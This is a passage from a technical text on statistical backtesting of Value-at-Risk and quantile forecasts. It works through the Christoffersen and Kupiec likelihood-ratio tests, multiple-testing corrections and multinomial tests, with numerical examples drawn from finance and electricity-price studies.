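Setting two probabilities equal is one restriction, so the critical values are again 3.84 and 6.63. The formula does not contain the quantile level $\alpha$, so the test does not check whether hits occur at the right frequency.

For calculation by hand there is a more convenient form. Let $e_{ij}$ be the count expected under independence, which is the row total times the column total divided by the grand total. Then

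$$LR_{ind}=2\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\ln\frac{n_{ij}}{e_{ij}} ,$$

where an empty cell contributes zero.

Conditional coverage requires more than equality, since both probabilities must be equal to $\alpha$. The joint statistic is

$$LR_{cc}=2\ln\frac{L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})}{L(\alpha,\alpha)} ,$$

with two restrictions and two degrees of freedom. In that case the chi-squared distribution has a simple form: the p-value is $e^{-LR_{cc}/2}$, and the critical value is $-2\ln\gamma$, or 5.99 at $\gamma$ = 5% and 9.21 at $\gamma$ = 1%. Undoing the logarithm, the tester rejects when the free model makes the observed hits at least $1/\gamma$ times as probable as the null hypothesis does, which is 20 times at the 5% level and 100 times at the 1% level.

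The joint statistic is also the sum of the other two. Inserting the one-rate model between the two likelihoods gives

$$\frac{L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})}{L(\alpha,\alpha)}=\frac{L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})}{L(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)}\times\frac{L(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)}{L(\alpha,\alpha)} ,$$

and taking logarithms turns the product into

$$LR_{cc}=LR_{ind}+LR_{uc} .$$

On the two short series from the first section, $LR_{ind}$ detects the clustering and $LR_{uc}$ detects the excess hits. The clustered series has $LR_{uc}$ = 0.01 and $LR_{ind}$ = 11.7. The series with too many hits has $LR_{uc}$ = 10.7 and, because it has six transitions of each kind, $LR_{ind}$ = 0. Both series fail the joint test at $\gamma$ = 1%, although 24 transitions are too few to rely on the chi-squared p-values.

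### What to do with the first day

The sum is exact only if $LR_{uc}$ uses the same days as $LR_{ind}$, because the likelihood $L(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)$, which covers the second day to the last, has to cancel. Kupiec's statistic usually also includes the first day, so its estimated hit rate differs slightly and the likelihoods don't cancel. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, gets the exact sum by dropping the initial observations from the frequency test too.

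The difference is usually tiny, but it can be noticeable if the first day is a hit. For a 1% forecast, four hits in 250 days give $LR_{uc}$ = 0.77. Dropping the first day leaves three hits in 249 days and lowers the statistic to 0.10.

A more serious error is to use different days within one likelihood ratio. A program may evaluate the free model on $T-1$ transitions but the null hypothesis on all $T$ days, including the first. If the first day is a hit, it multiplies the null likelihood by $\alpha$ and adds $-2\ln\alpha$ to the statistic. For $\alpha$ = 1% the increase is 9.21, which equals the critical value at $\gamma$ = 1%, so a valid forecast could fail just because of a hit on the first day.

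Dumitrescu and colleagues traced a disagreement in the literature to the number of days used under the null hypothesis. Two earlier studies had found that the joint test rejected valid forecasts too often in small samples. Dumitrescu and colleagues used $T-1$ days under both hypotheses and found that it rejected them too rarely. When they switched to $T$ days under the null hypothesis, they reproduced the earlier results exactly.

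### A perfect frequency with clustered hits

Consider a 5% quantile forecast with a record of 1,000 transitions. The expected counts under independence are in brackets.

| | No hit next day | Hit next day | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a non-hit | 910 (902.5) | 40 (47.5) | 4.2% |
| After a hit | 40 (47.5) | 10 (2.5) | 20% |

There are 50 hits in 1,000 days, precisely the promised 5%, so $LR_{uc}$ = 0. But a hit is nearly five times as likely after a hit as after a non-hit, and the record contains ten adjacent pairs where independence would produce two or three. The independence statistic is

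$$LR_{ind}=2\left[910\ln\frac{910}{902.5}+2\times 40\ln\frac{40}{47.5}+10\ln\frac{10}{2.5}\right]=2\,(7.53-13.75+13.86)=15.3 .$$

Since $LR_{uc}$ is zero, $LR_{cc}$ is also 15.3. Both statistics exceed their critical values at $\gamma$ = 1%, with p-values of about 0.01% for $LR_{ind}$ and 0.05% for $LR_{cc}$.

For a bank, the reported 5% VaR is a 20% VaR on the day after a hit. A baker with this record runs out of bread on the promised share of days, but each time has a one-in-five chance of running out again the next day.

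$LR_{ind}$ also grows when hits fall on consecutive days less often than independence implies. If the same 50 hits had included no adjacent pair, the statistic would have been 5.3, enough to reject independence at $\gamma$ = 5%. A forecaster who raises the forecast too far after every hit could produce such a record, but it could also arise by chance. Fifty hits scattered at random over 1,000 days include no adjacent pair about 8% of the time, whereas the chi-squared p-value for this result is 2%. Even with a long record, the chi-squared approximation can be poor when the test depends on a cell with an expected count of two or three.

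### One adjacent pair in a year

For a 1% forecast and one year of data, that cell is almost always empty. Suppose a bank has three hits in 250 days, two of them on consecutive days, with no hit on the first or the last day. The counts are $n_{00}$ = 244, $n_{01}$ = 2, $n_{10}$ = 2 and $n_{11}$ = 1. The hit rate is 0.8% after a non-hit and 33% after a hit. The expected count for adjacent pairs is 3 × 3 / 249, or 0.036, and

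$$LR_{ind}=2\left[244\ln\frac{244}{243.04}+2\times2\ln\frac{2}{2.964}+\ln\frac{1}{0.0361}\right]=5.43 .$$

The frequency is close to perfect, with $LR_{uc}$ = 0.10, so $LR_{cc}$ = 5.52.

| Statistic | Value | p-value | $\gamma$ = 5% | $\gamma$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $LR_{uc}$ | 0.10 | 75% | pass | pass |
| $LR_{ind}$ | 5.43 | 2.0% | reject | pass |
| $LR_{cc}$ | 5.52 | 6.3% | pass | pass |

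At $\gamma$ = 5%, the forecasts fail the independence test but pass the joint test, which includes it. The failure depends on a single pair of consecutive hits. If the second hit had come a day later, $LR_{ind}$ would have been 0.07.

The rejection is reasonable. With valid forecasts, each of the 249 transitions has a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of being a pair of adjacent hits, so we expect about 0.025 pairs a year, or one every 40 years. Given three hits, the chance that at least two fall on consecutive days is 2.4%, so the p-value of 2.0% is about right and the pair is evidence of clustering. But the strength of the clustering is very uncertain. The estimate that a third of hits are followed by another the next day rests on only three hits, and an exact 95% confidence interval for one success in three trials runs from about 1% to 91%. The true probability after a hit could be the intended 1% or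 far higher. A single market event that caused two days of losses would produce the same record as a model that never adapts.

The effect of one adjacent pair depends on the number of other hits. The next table shows the same calculation for 250 days with two to six hits, including one adjacent pair, and again no hit on the first or last day.

| Hits | $LR_{uc}$ | $LR_{ind}$ | $LR_{cc}$ | Rejections at $\gamma$ = 5% |
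|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 7.49 | 7.60 | independence, joint |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5.43 | 5.52 | independence |
| 4 | 0.78 | 4.11 | 4.89 | independence |
| 5 | 1.98 | 3.15 | 5.13 | none |
| 6 | 3.58 | 2.42 | 6.01 | joint |

As hits become more common, a pair of consecutive hits becomes less surprising and $LR_{ind}$ falls. A bank that fails the independence test can therefore pass it by having two more hits elsewhere in the year. The arithmetic is correct, but this is a good reason not to look at $LR_{ind}$ alone.

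With valid 1% forecasts, about 97.6% of years have no hits on consecutive days, and in those years $LR_{ind}$ almost never rejects. Adding up the probabilities of the records that do lead to rejection gives a true size of about 1.4% at $\gamma$ = 5%. The joint test also rejects less often than the intended 5%. In simulations by Dumitrescu and colleagues, it rejected about 1% of valid 1% forecasts after 250 days and about 3% after 1,500. For $\alpha$ = 5%, the rate after 250 days was about 4%.

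Those simulations leave out samples without hits, where $\hat\pi_{11}$ can't be calculated because no day follows a hit. If $LR_{ind}$ is set to zero for a year without hits, $LR_{cc}$ = $LR_{uc}$ = 5.01. At $\gamma$ = 5%, such a year fails Kupiec's test but passes Christoffersen's joint test, because 5.01 is below the joint test's critical value of 5.99.

Wallis (2001) recast the likelihood-ratio tests of interval forecasts as Pearson chi-squared tests, which use the same table of counts. They add up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Most introductory statistics courses teach this method, and Wallis hoped its familiarity would make the tests more accessible. The two versions give similar answers in long records with many hits. In the one-pair example, however, the Pearson statistic is 26.3 while $LR_{ind}$ is 5.43, because the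 Pearson version divides the single pair's squared difference by an expected count of 0.036. Under the chi-squared distribution, 26.3 has a p-value below one in a million, although the event has a probability of 2.4%. Wallis also considered the exact small-sample distributions of these statistics, and when hits are rare, only an exact or simulated p-value is worth reporting with the Pearson version.

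### Joint or separate tests

A joint test can pass forecasts that fail one of its parts because its critical value allows for chance variation in both the frequency and the clustering of hits. In the one-pair example, adding the frequency requirement raised the statistic by only 0.10 but raised the critical value by 2.15. When forecasts are at fault in only one respect, the allowance for the other makes that fault harder to detect.

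Campbell compared the power of the two tests by simulation. He took a 5% VaR with the right overall frequency of hits, but with a hit probability of 20% after a hit and 4.2% after a non-hit, as in the example with 1,000 transitions. With one year of daily data, the independence test detected the clustering 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. A year has roughly a quarter as many transitions as the example, so a typical $LR_{ind}$ is about a quarter of 15.3, or 3.8. This is almost exactly the critical value at $\gamma$ = 5%, so the independence test should reject in about half of all years. For the joint test, $LR_{uc}$ adds about 1.4 on average, which does not make up for the higher critical value.

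A loss of six points of power is modest. Campbell concludes that a separate test is better when the tester has prior reason to suspect one particular fault. A supervisor examining a VaR model with constant volatility has such a reason, since clustered hits are the obvious fault to expect from that model. When the tester has no such reason, the joint test checks for both faults, and it sometimes rejects a model by combining weak evidence of each. In the last row of the table, six hits with one adjacent pair pass both separate tests but fail the joint one.

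The joint test has a much larger advantage over a simple count of hits. Dumitrescu and colleagues simulated returns with changing volatility and forecast the 5% VaR by historical simulation from the past 250 returns, a method that gets the frequency nearly right but adapts slowly. They corrected the critical values for small samples. With 250 forecasts, the frequency test rejected 23% of the time and the joint test 33%. With 1,500 forecasts, the frequency test's rejection rate fell to 13%, because the overall hit rate came close to 5% over long periods, while the joint test's rate rose to 52%. Even with six years of data, the joint test missed nearly half of these forecasts, partly because it checks for dependence only on the previous day. Later tests try to remove this limitation.

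A tester could instead run the frequency and independence tests separately and reject the forecasts if either fails. In long series the two statistics are independent when the forecasts are valid, so with $\gamma$ = 5% for each, the overall false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Using $\gamma$ = 2.53% for each brings the overall rate back to 5% and raises both critical values to 5.00. The one-pair example would still fail on $LR_{ind}$, even though it passes the joint test, which has the same overall false-alarm rate. Separate tests are better than the joint test at catching one large fault but worse at catching two moderate ones.

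A backtest report should therefore give all three statistics, along with the four transition counts and the number of days. Pajhede recommends using $LR_{uc}$ and $LR_{ind}$ to see whether a joint rejection comes from the frequency of hits, their dependence or both. To keep the stated false-alarm rate, the tester should choose the deciding test before seeing the results. Otherwise, with the one-pair record, a bank could cite the joint test and its supervisor the independence test, and both would be reporting correctly.

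The two parts do not fully separate frequency from clustering, because clustering makes the number of hits vary more than $LR_{uc}$ allows for. If the hit rate is 20% after a hit and 4.2% otherwise, Kupiec's test at $\gamma$ = 5% would reject about 9% of long series even though the true overall frequency is exactly 5%. The frequency may therefore be correct even when both parts reject. In long series, a wrong but constant hit probability does not change the distribution of $LR_{ind}$.

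### Two-sided intervals

The tests apply to intervals with the same formulas. The tester codes a day as 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside, and $\alpha$ becomes the total probability of a miss, which is 10% for a 90% interval. Dumitrescu and colleagues point out that VaR is a one-sided interval. The forecast region can also have gaps. If a currency will probably either hold its peg or collapse, the smallest region with 90% probability may consist of two separate ranges, and a miss is an outcome outside both.

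The same paper tried the tests on real data, using intervals that the researchers had reason to think were wrong. They fitted a simple linear model to daily returns on the S&P 500 in the 1950s and on Japan's Nikkei index around 1990, periods for which a specification test had strongly rejected linearity, and made 250 interval forecasts for each. For the S&P 500, the joint test rejected the intervals with a 1% miss probability but not those with 5%. The independence test did not reject independence for either index, although the researchers' own test, which counts hits in blocks of 25 days, found clusters in both. Rejecting linearity does not prove that the misses must cluster, so this evidence is only suggestive.

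Coding a miss as 1 whichever side it falls on discards its direction. A forecaster whose intervals are the right width but sit too low will have too many misses above and too few below, and the two errors partly cancel in the total. If the centre of a 90% interval is too low by 0.3 standard deviations, a normally distributed outcome falls above the interval 8.9% of the time and below it 2.6% of the time, instead of 5% each. A typical record of 250 days might look like this:

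| | Misses | Expected | $LR_{uc}$ | $\gamma$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 22 | 12.5 | 6.26 | reject |
| Below | 7 | 12.5 | 3.01 | pass |
| Both sides pooled | 29 | 25 | 0.68 | pass |

The pooled count looks unremarkable, but the bias shows in the count of misses above. Pooling can hide dependence in the same way. Suppose that after a miss above, the probability of another miss above rises to 9% and the probability of a miss below falls to 1%. The total is still 10%, so the pooled independence test cannot detect the pattern at any sample size.

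The remedy is to treat the two limits as separate quantile forecasts, each with its own hit series. Tomlinson, Greenwood and Mucha-Kruczyński (2022), in *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts*, did this for six large share indices, with one hit series for extreme losses and another for extreme gains. Their account of the March 2020 market crash also shows that separate series can miss clustering across the two tails. The S&P 500 fell by 9.5% on 12 March. Over the next twelve trading days it had five losses of between 2.9% and 12.0% and five gains of between 3.4% and 9.4%. If an interval had been too narrow for those weeks, returns would have fallen outside it on both sides, often in quick succession, and a series that recorded only losses would show gaps where the gains fell.

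Pooling therefore suits a forecaster worried about the width of the intervals, as Christoffersen was. When volatility rises, misses become more likely on both sides, and the pooled series has twice as many of them as either separate series, which makes the change easier to detect. Separate series suit a forecaster who may have the centre wrong or who cares about only one side. For the baker, running out of bread and throwing it away have different costs.

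A tester can also keep both kinds of information by using three states (below, inside and above) instead of two. The transition table then has nine cells, and the joint test has six degrees of freedom, four for independence and two for the frequencies. *A likelihood ratio and Markov Chain based method to evaluate density forecasting* (2014) builds on this idea to extend Christoffersen's method to forecasts of a whole probability distribution. But every added state spreads the same data over more cells. With a 90% interval and a year of data, valid forecasts produce on average only about 0.6 cases of one miss above followed by another, so the three-state test has the problem of the single adjacent pair even at a miss probability of 5% on each side, not just at 1%.

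## From one quantile level to many: how the significance level decides which levels pass

Forecasters often issue several quantiles of the same outcome. A baker may want the 5% quantile of demand to decide how many loaves to bake, and the median, which is the 50% quantile, to order flour. A tester can run Kupiec's test once for each level and list the levels that pass, but the list depends on $\gamma$ as well as on the forecasts. For 1,000 days, these hit counts pass:

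| Quantile level | Expected hits | Pass at $\gamma$ = 5% | Pass at $\gamma$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 1% | 10 | 5 to 16 | 4 to 19 |
| $\alpha$ = 5% | 50 | 38 to 64 | 34 to 68 |
| $\alpha$ = 50% | 500 | 470 to 530 | 460 to 540 |

Every count that passes at $\gamma$ = 5% also passes at $\gamma$ = 1%, so lowering the significance level can only add quantile levels to the list.

Suppose a forecaster has 18 hits at the 1% level, 66 at the 5% level and 535 at the 50% level. Kupiec's test statistics are 5.23, 4.92 and 4.90. All three levels fail at $\gamma$ = 5%, where the critical value is 3.84, and all three pass at $\gamma$ = 1%, where it is 6.63. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who reports that every level passed and a critic who reports that none did are both telling the truth. Readers could see both results if the report gave the p-values,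 which are 2.2%, 2.7% and 2.7%.

Small-sample error in the test's size doesn't explain this disagreement. With 250 days and $\alpha$ = 1%, the true size was far from $\gamma$, but with 1,000 days it is close to $\gamma$. The test then rejects valid 1% forecasts 5.5% of the time at $\gamma$ = 5% and 1.3% of the time at $\gamma$ = 1%.

### Why tail levels can pass with large errors

If hits are independent, the observed hit rate of a valid forecast has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/T}$. A level therefore passes, approximately, when its hit rate lies within

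$$\alpha \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{T}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for $\gamma$ = 5% and 2.58 for $\gamma$ = 1%. Cipollini, Gallo and Palandri (2023), in *Modeling and evaluating conditional quantile dynamics in VaR forecasts*, use the same standard deviation as a benchmark for a perfect forecaster over 250 days. It is 1.90 percentage points at $\alpha$ = 10%, 1.38 at $\alpha$ = 5% and 0.63 at $\alpha$ = 1%. The absolute error shrinks towards the tail, but the level shrinks faster. As a share of $\alpha$, the error rises from 19% to 28% and then to 63%.

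For 1,000 days, the formula gives these margins, with the margin as a share of $\alpha$ in brackets:

| Quantile level | $\gamma$ = 5% | $\gamma$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 1% | ±0.62 points (62%) | ±0.81 points (81%) |
| $\alpha$ = 5% | ±1.35 points (27%) | ±1.78 points (36%) |
| $\alpha$ = 50% | ±3.10 points (6%) | ±4.07 points (8%) |

Over 1,000 days, a 1% forecast can pass at a significance level of $\gamma$ = 1% with nearly twice the intended number of hits, whereas a median forecast fails if its hit rate is off by a tenth (for example, 55% instead of 50%). Checking the 1% forecast with the same relative precision as the median would require 99,000 days, or nearly 400 years of trading.

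Suppose hits are 30% too frequent at every level, so that the true rates are 1.3%, 6.5% and 65%. At $\gamma$ = 5%, the 1% level fails about 17% of the time, the 5% level about 52% and the median almost always. At $\gamma$ = 1%, the first two figures fall to about 4% and 32%, and the most likely result is that both tail levels pass and the median fails. The relative error is the same at all three levels, but the test has less power in the tail, so this result does not show that the forecaster understands extremes better than ordinary days.

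Relative errors in the hit rate do exaggerate the differences between levels, because a small shift in a tail forecast changes its hit rate by a large proportion. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the three forecasts, with true hit rates of 1.8%, 6.6% and 53.5%, miss the correct quantiles by 0.23, 0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations. The tail forecast is still the worst, but its miss is less than three times the median forecast's, while its relative excess of hits is more than ten times as large.

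### Electricity prices, hour by hour

Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, shows the effect of $\gamma$ by reporting how many forecasts passed at each significance level. He forecast next-day electricity prices on the German EPEX and Spanish OMIE markets from June 2017 to December 2023, a period that includes the pandemic and the price shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He ran a separate Kupiec test for each hour of the day, using 2,377 daily forecasts per test.

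His best method, SQRF, starts from five forecasts of the price itself. It turns each into a probability forecast with a smoothed form of quantile regression, which fits quantiles directly to past data, and then averages the five probability forecasts. The table shows how many of the 24 hours passed, and $\alpha$ is the interval's intended miss probability.

| Interval | Market | Hours passing at $\gamma$ = 1% | Hours passing at $\gamma$ = 5% |
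|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ($\alpha$ = 50%) | EPEX | 24 | 21 |
| | OMIE | 24 | 22 |
| 70% ($\alpha$ = 30%) | EPEX | 23 | 18 |
| | OMIE | 24 | 23 |
| 90% ($\alpha$ = 10%) | EPEX | 10 | 2 |
| | OMIE | 17 | 11 |

Uniejewski marks a method as reliable if at least 12 of the 24 hours pass. By this rule, SQRF's 90% intervals for the Spanish market are reliable at $\gamma$ = 1% but miss the mark by one hour at $\gamma$ = 5%. (He gives two asterisks for passing at 5% and one for passing at 1%. That is the right order for a test that forecasters hope to pass, but the opposite of the usual convention.)

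With 2,377 days and $\alpha$ = 10%, an interval passes at $\gamma$ = 5% if it covers roughly 88.8% to 91.2% of prices, and at $\gamma$ = 1% if it covers roughly 88.4% to 91.6%. SQRF's average coverage in Spain was 88.6%, between the two lower limits, which is why many hours passed at $\gamma$ = 1% but failed at 5%. In Germany the average was 88.1%, below both limits, and most hours failed at both levels.

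A simpler method in the same study shows how much the quantile level matters. It adds errors from a fitted Johnson distribution, a flexible bell-shaped curve, to a price forecast. In Germany its 50% intervals covered 47.3% of prices and its 90% intervals covered 87.2%, both just under 3 percentage points short. At $\gamma$ = 1%, 11 hours passed for the 50% intervals and none for the 90% intervals. The shortfall raised the number of misses by about 5% for the 50% intervals and 28% for the 90% intervals, and with more than six years of data, the test had enough power to detect the larger relative error.

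### Counting assets that pass

In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) fine-tuned TimesFM, a Google model with 200 million parameters, on stock returns. Its original training data included web searches, traffic and weather, but no financial data. They then used pass counts to compare its VaR forecasts with those of established methods for the S&P 100 index and 91 of its stocks, over 2,268 days from January 2015 to September 2023.

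The next table shows how many of the 92 assets passed for three models at three of the four VaR levels. Each cell gives the number that passed at $\gamma$ = 1% and then at $\gamma$ = 5%. The TimesFM row is for the version trained to forecast one day ahead. GAS is an econometric model that updates its VaR after each return, and historical simulation used the past 512 returns.

| | Kupiec, $\alpha$ = 1% | Kupiec, $\alpha$ = 5% | Kupiec, $\alpha$ = 10% | Joint test, $\alpha$ = 1% | Joint test, $\alpha$ = 5% | Joint test, $\alpha$ = 10% |
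|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 77, 65 | 91, 87 | 92, 91 | 79, 67 | 82, 62 | 88, 79 |
| GAS | 69, 56 | 87, 81 | 89, 81 | 72, 61 | 80, 66 | 84, 74 |
| Historical simulation | 83, 64 | 86, 78 | 90, 82 | 43, 37 | 24, 10 | 40, 16 |

The significance level affects the ranking of the models as well as the number of passes. On Christoffersen's joint test at the 5% VaR level, TimesFM leads GAS by 82 passes to 80 at $\gamma$ = 1% but trails by 62 to 66 at $\gamma$ = 5%. On Kupiec's test at the 1% VaR level, historical simulation leads TimesFM by 83 to 77 at $\gamma$ = 1% but trails by 64 to 65 at $\gamma$ = 5%. Neither reversal means much, because the margins are small and stocks tend to have their hits on the same days. Across all four VaR levels and three significance levels, TimesFM had the most joint-test passes, or tied for the most, in 11 of 12 cases. This overall result is better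 evidence than any single comparison, although the 12 cases share the same returns.

By contrast, the gap between historical simulation's two sets of results does not depend on $\gamma$. Its 5% VaR has about the right frequency of hits for most stocks but fails the joint test for at least 68 of the 92 assets, as one would expect from a method that adapts slowly to volatility.

The number of assets that pass also depends on the test's power at each level. With 2,268 days and $\gamma$ = 5%, a 1% VaR passes if its hit rate is within about 41% of the target, while a 10% VaR must be within 12%, so a pass at the 1% level is weaker evidence of accurate coverage. TimesFM nevertheless had 27 failures at the 1% level and one at the 10% level. Since it failed more often where the test was more lenient, its relative errors in the hit rate must generally have been larger in the far tail.

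### How many failures to expect by chance

Even a perfect forecaster can fail some tests by chance. If 24 tests are independent and each has a true size of $\gamma$, the probability of passing them all is $(1-\gamma)^{24}$, which is 29% at $\gamma$ = 5% and 79% at $\gamma$ = 1%. The expected number of failures is 1.2 at $\gamma$ = 5% and 0.24 at $\gamma$ = 1%. A tester who requires a forecaster to pass all 24 tests at $\gamma$ = 5% would therefore reject most perfect forecasters.

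The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of any false rejection among $m$ tests at or below $\gamma$, the tester uses a significance level of $\gamma/m$ for each test. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. For 24 tests and an overall $\gamma$ of 5%, each test runs at 0.21%, and Kupiec's statistic must exceed about 9.5 instead of 3.84 to reject.

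Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and rejects at least as often. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\gamma/m$, the next with $\gamma/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For example, suppose $\gamma = 5\%$ and three levels have p-values of 1.2%, 2.1% and 4.0%. Bonferroni's correction compares each p-value with 1.67% and rejects only the first level. Holm's compares them with 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%, and rejects all three.

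Both corrections suit a tester who wants to identify which levels are wrong and rarely reject any correct level. They reduce power, which is already low at tail levels. The forecaster with 18, 66 and 535 hits fails at every level without a correction but passes at every level with either one, because the smallest p-value, 2.2%, is above 1.67%.

Corrections are also more cautious than they need to be when the tests overlap, as tests at neighbouring levels do. An outcome beyond the 5% quantile forecast is necessarily beyond the 10% one too. For two levels $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2$, the probability of a hit at both is simply $\alpha_1$, which gives the covariance $\alpha_1(1-\alpha_2)$ that Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, use in their tests. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation

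$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_1(1-\alpha_2)}{\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1)}} .$$

The correlation is 0.69 between the 5% and 10% quantile levels, 0.44 between 1% and 5%, and 0.10 between 1% and 50%. If a valid forecast fails by chance at the 5% quantile level, it also fails at the 10% level about a third of the time, compared with one time in twenty if the tests were independent. Two failures at neighbouring levels may therefore reflect one unlucky run of outcomes. Uniejewski's method produces 99 percentiles for every hour, but testing all of them would not provide 99 separate pieces of evidence.

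A tester can also check whether there are too many failures overall. With 24 independent tests at $\gamma$ = 5%, valid forecasts produce three or more failures 11.6% of the time and four or more 3.0% of the time, so four failures are enough to reject the set as a whole. At $\gamma$ = 1%, two failures are enough, since valid forecasts produce two or more 2.4% of the time. By this standard, the three failures among SQRF's 50% intervals in Germany are unremarkable.

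The same method's 90% intervals in Spain look much worse. They failed in seven hours at $\gamma$ = 1%, where perfect forecasts would fail in 0.24 on average. If the hours were independent, the probability of seven or more failures would be about three in a billion. They are not independent, because a cold spell or a shortage of wind can move prices all day. But the expected number of failures is the same however the tests are related, and the probability of $k$ or more failures is at most that number divided by $k$. For seven failures the bound is 0.24/7, or 3.4%, so these intervals fail as a set at an overall 5% level even under the worst possible dependence between hours. Perfect forecasts would pass in 23 or 24 hours on average, so requiring a pass in only a majority of hours is lenient.

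### Pooling many series at one level

Pooling the hits from many series at the same quantile level solves the problem of rare hits, since 92 stocks over two years should produce hundreds of them at the 1% level, but it also lets errors cancel. In *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, Chen and Zhou (2026) simulated 100 series of 500 days in which 20 had a hit rate of 2.5%, 60 had 0.5% and 20 had the correct 1%. The average is exactly 1%, so a pooled test is unlikely to reject even though four-fifths of the forecasts are wrong.

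To solve this, Chen and Zhou pool the series within many overlapping groups and look at the group whose hit rate deviates most from the target. They arrange the series in a circle and take every run of $q$ neighbours as a group. If the number of series and $q$ have no common factor, the average hit rate can equal the target in every group only if the hit rate of every series does. For example, with four series in groups of two, equal-sized errors with signs +, –, +, – cancel in every group, but with three series no errors can do so. Because the groups overlap, Chen and Zhou find the critical value by simulation, repeatedly giving each day's pooled result a random weight.

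Larger groups have more hits and a more accurate false-alarm rate, but they let more errors cancel. The method also requires that most series be only weakly related. Chen and Zhou checked this for 92 stocks in the S&P 100 and found that extreme losses, after allowing for each stock's own volatility, mostly coincided within small groups of companies. They then tested 1% VaR forecasts for 2023 and 2024 from three versions of a volatility model, and all three passed with p-values between 70% and 91%. Both years were fairly calm, so the result is little evidence of how the models would do in a crash, when losses across all sectors tend to occur together.

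### Testing all levels at once

A joint test over levels uses the correlation between them instead of merely guarding against it. The oldest is Pearson's chi-squared test. With $m$ quantile levels, every outcome falls into one of $m+1$ ranges between neighbouring forecasts. If $O_k$ is the number of outcomes in range $k$ and $E_k$ the number expected, the statistic is

$$Q=\sum_{k=0}^{m}\frac{(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k},$$

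which the tester compares with a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. Gordy and McNeil prove that $Q$ equals the statistic one gets by taking the excess hits at all $m$ levels together and adjusting for their covariances. $Q$ is thus a test of all the hit rates at once, even though its formula contains only the ranges.

The forecaster with 18, 66 and 535 hits has this record:

| Outcome | Observed | Expected | Contribution to $Q$ |
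|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the 1% forecast | 18 | 10 | 6.40 |
| Between the 1% and 5% forecasts | 48 | 40 | 1.60 |
| Between the 5% and 50% forecasts | 469 | 450 | 0.80 |
| Not beyond the 50% forecast | 465 | 500 | 2.45 |

The total is 11.25, with a p-value of 1.04%. This p-value is lower than the one at any single level because three moderate faults that only partly overlap are stronger evidence than one. The forecasts fail at $\gamma$ = 5% and narrowly pass at $\gamma$ = 1%.

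Campbell measured how much power $Q$ adds in one year of daily data. He simulated profits and losses with changing volatility and compared Kupiec's test at the 1% level with $Q$ at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels, running both tests at $\gamma$ = 5%. Against the worst of three VaR models, which assumed constant volatility, $Q$ had a power of 33.3% and Kupiec's test 25.5%. Against historical simulation, $Q$ had 14.8% and Kupiec's test 11.8%. Neither test could detect the third model, which was based on a weighted average of past squared returns. It stayed close to the true volatility and failed each test about 5% of the time.

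The gain was larger when a bank understated its risk every day by the same proportion:

| VaR too small by | Power of $Q$ | Power of Kupiec's test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 35.9% | 19.4% |
| 15% | 63.8% | 43.8% |
| 20% | 86.0% | 69.0% |

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of $Q$. Campbell's figures for Kupiec's test are close to the binomial probabilities of seven or more hits in 255 days. Valid forecasts produce that many in only about 1.5% of years, well below the nominal 5% false-alarm rate of $Q$. Some of the extra power therefore comes from a less strict threshold for rejection.

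Campbell also raises the objection of principle that a test that includes the 10% level can reject a model for a fault that doesn't matter to its users. A bank may have built its model to describe extreme losses and have little interest in whether losses exceed its 10% VaR at the right rate. The tester can limit this problem by choosing only levels that someone relies on.

Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, use only levels in the tail. They wanted a simple check on expected shortfall, which is approximately the average of VaR at several levels. When they use four levels, these are 2.5%, 1.875%, 1.25% and 0.625%. They compare Pearson's test, a correction by Nass that rescales $Q$ to allow for small expected counts, and a likelihood-ratio test. The free model in their likelihood-ratio test has only two parameters, which shift and stretch a normal distribution, rather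 than a separate probability for each range, so empty ranges cause no trouble.

In their simulations, the forecaster assumes a normal distribution with the correct variance, but losses follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom or, for a heavier tail, three. The table gives rejection rates at $\gamma$ = 5%, with the number of levels in brackets. The single-level test is one-sided and uses the standardised hit count at $\alpha$ = 1%.

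| | Single level | Pearson (4) | Nass (4) | Likelihood ratio (4) | Likelihood ratio (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid forecasts, 250 days | 4.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Five degrees of freedom, 250 days | 17.7% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 21.6% |
| Three degrees of freedom, 250 days | 13.5% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 24.4% | 35.4% |
| Five degrees of freedom, 1,000 days | 33.0% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 46.4% | 61.8% |
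| Three degrees of freedom, 1,000 days | 22.3% | 55.6% | 54.1% | 75.4% | 87.7% |

With one year of data, Pearson's test on four levels is no better than counting hits at one level. With four years, all the joint tests are better than the single-level count, most clearly when the tail is heaviest. At the 1% level, the two t distributions have almost the same quantile, 12% to 13% above the normal one, but their expected shortfalls exceed the normal figure by 17% and 24%. A test at that level alone therefore can't show that one is riskier.

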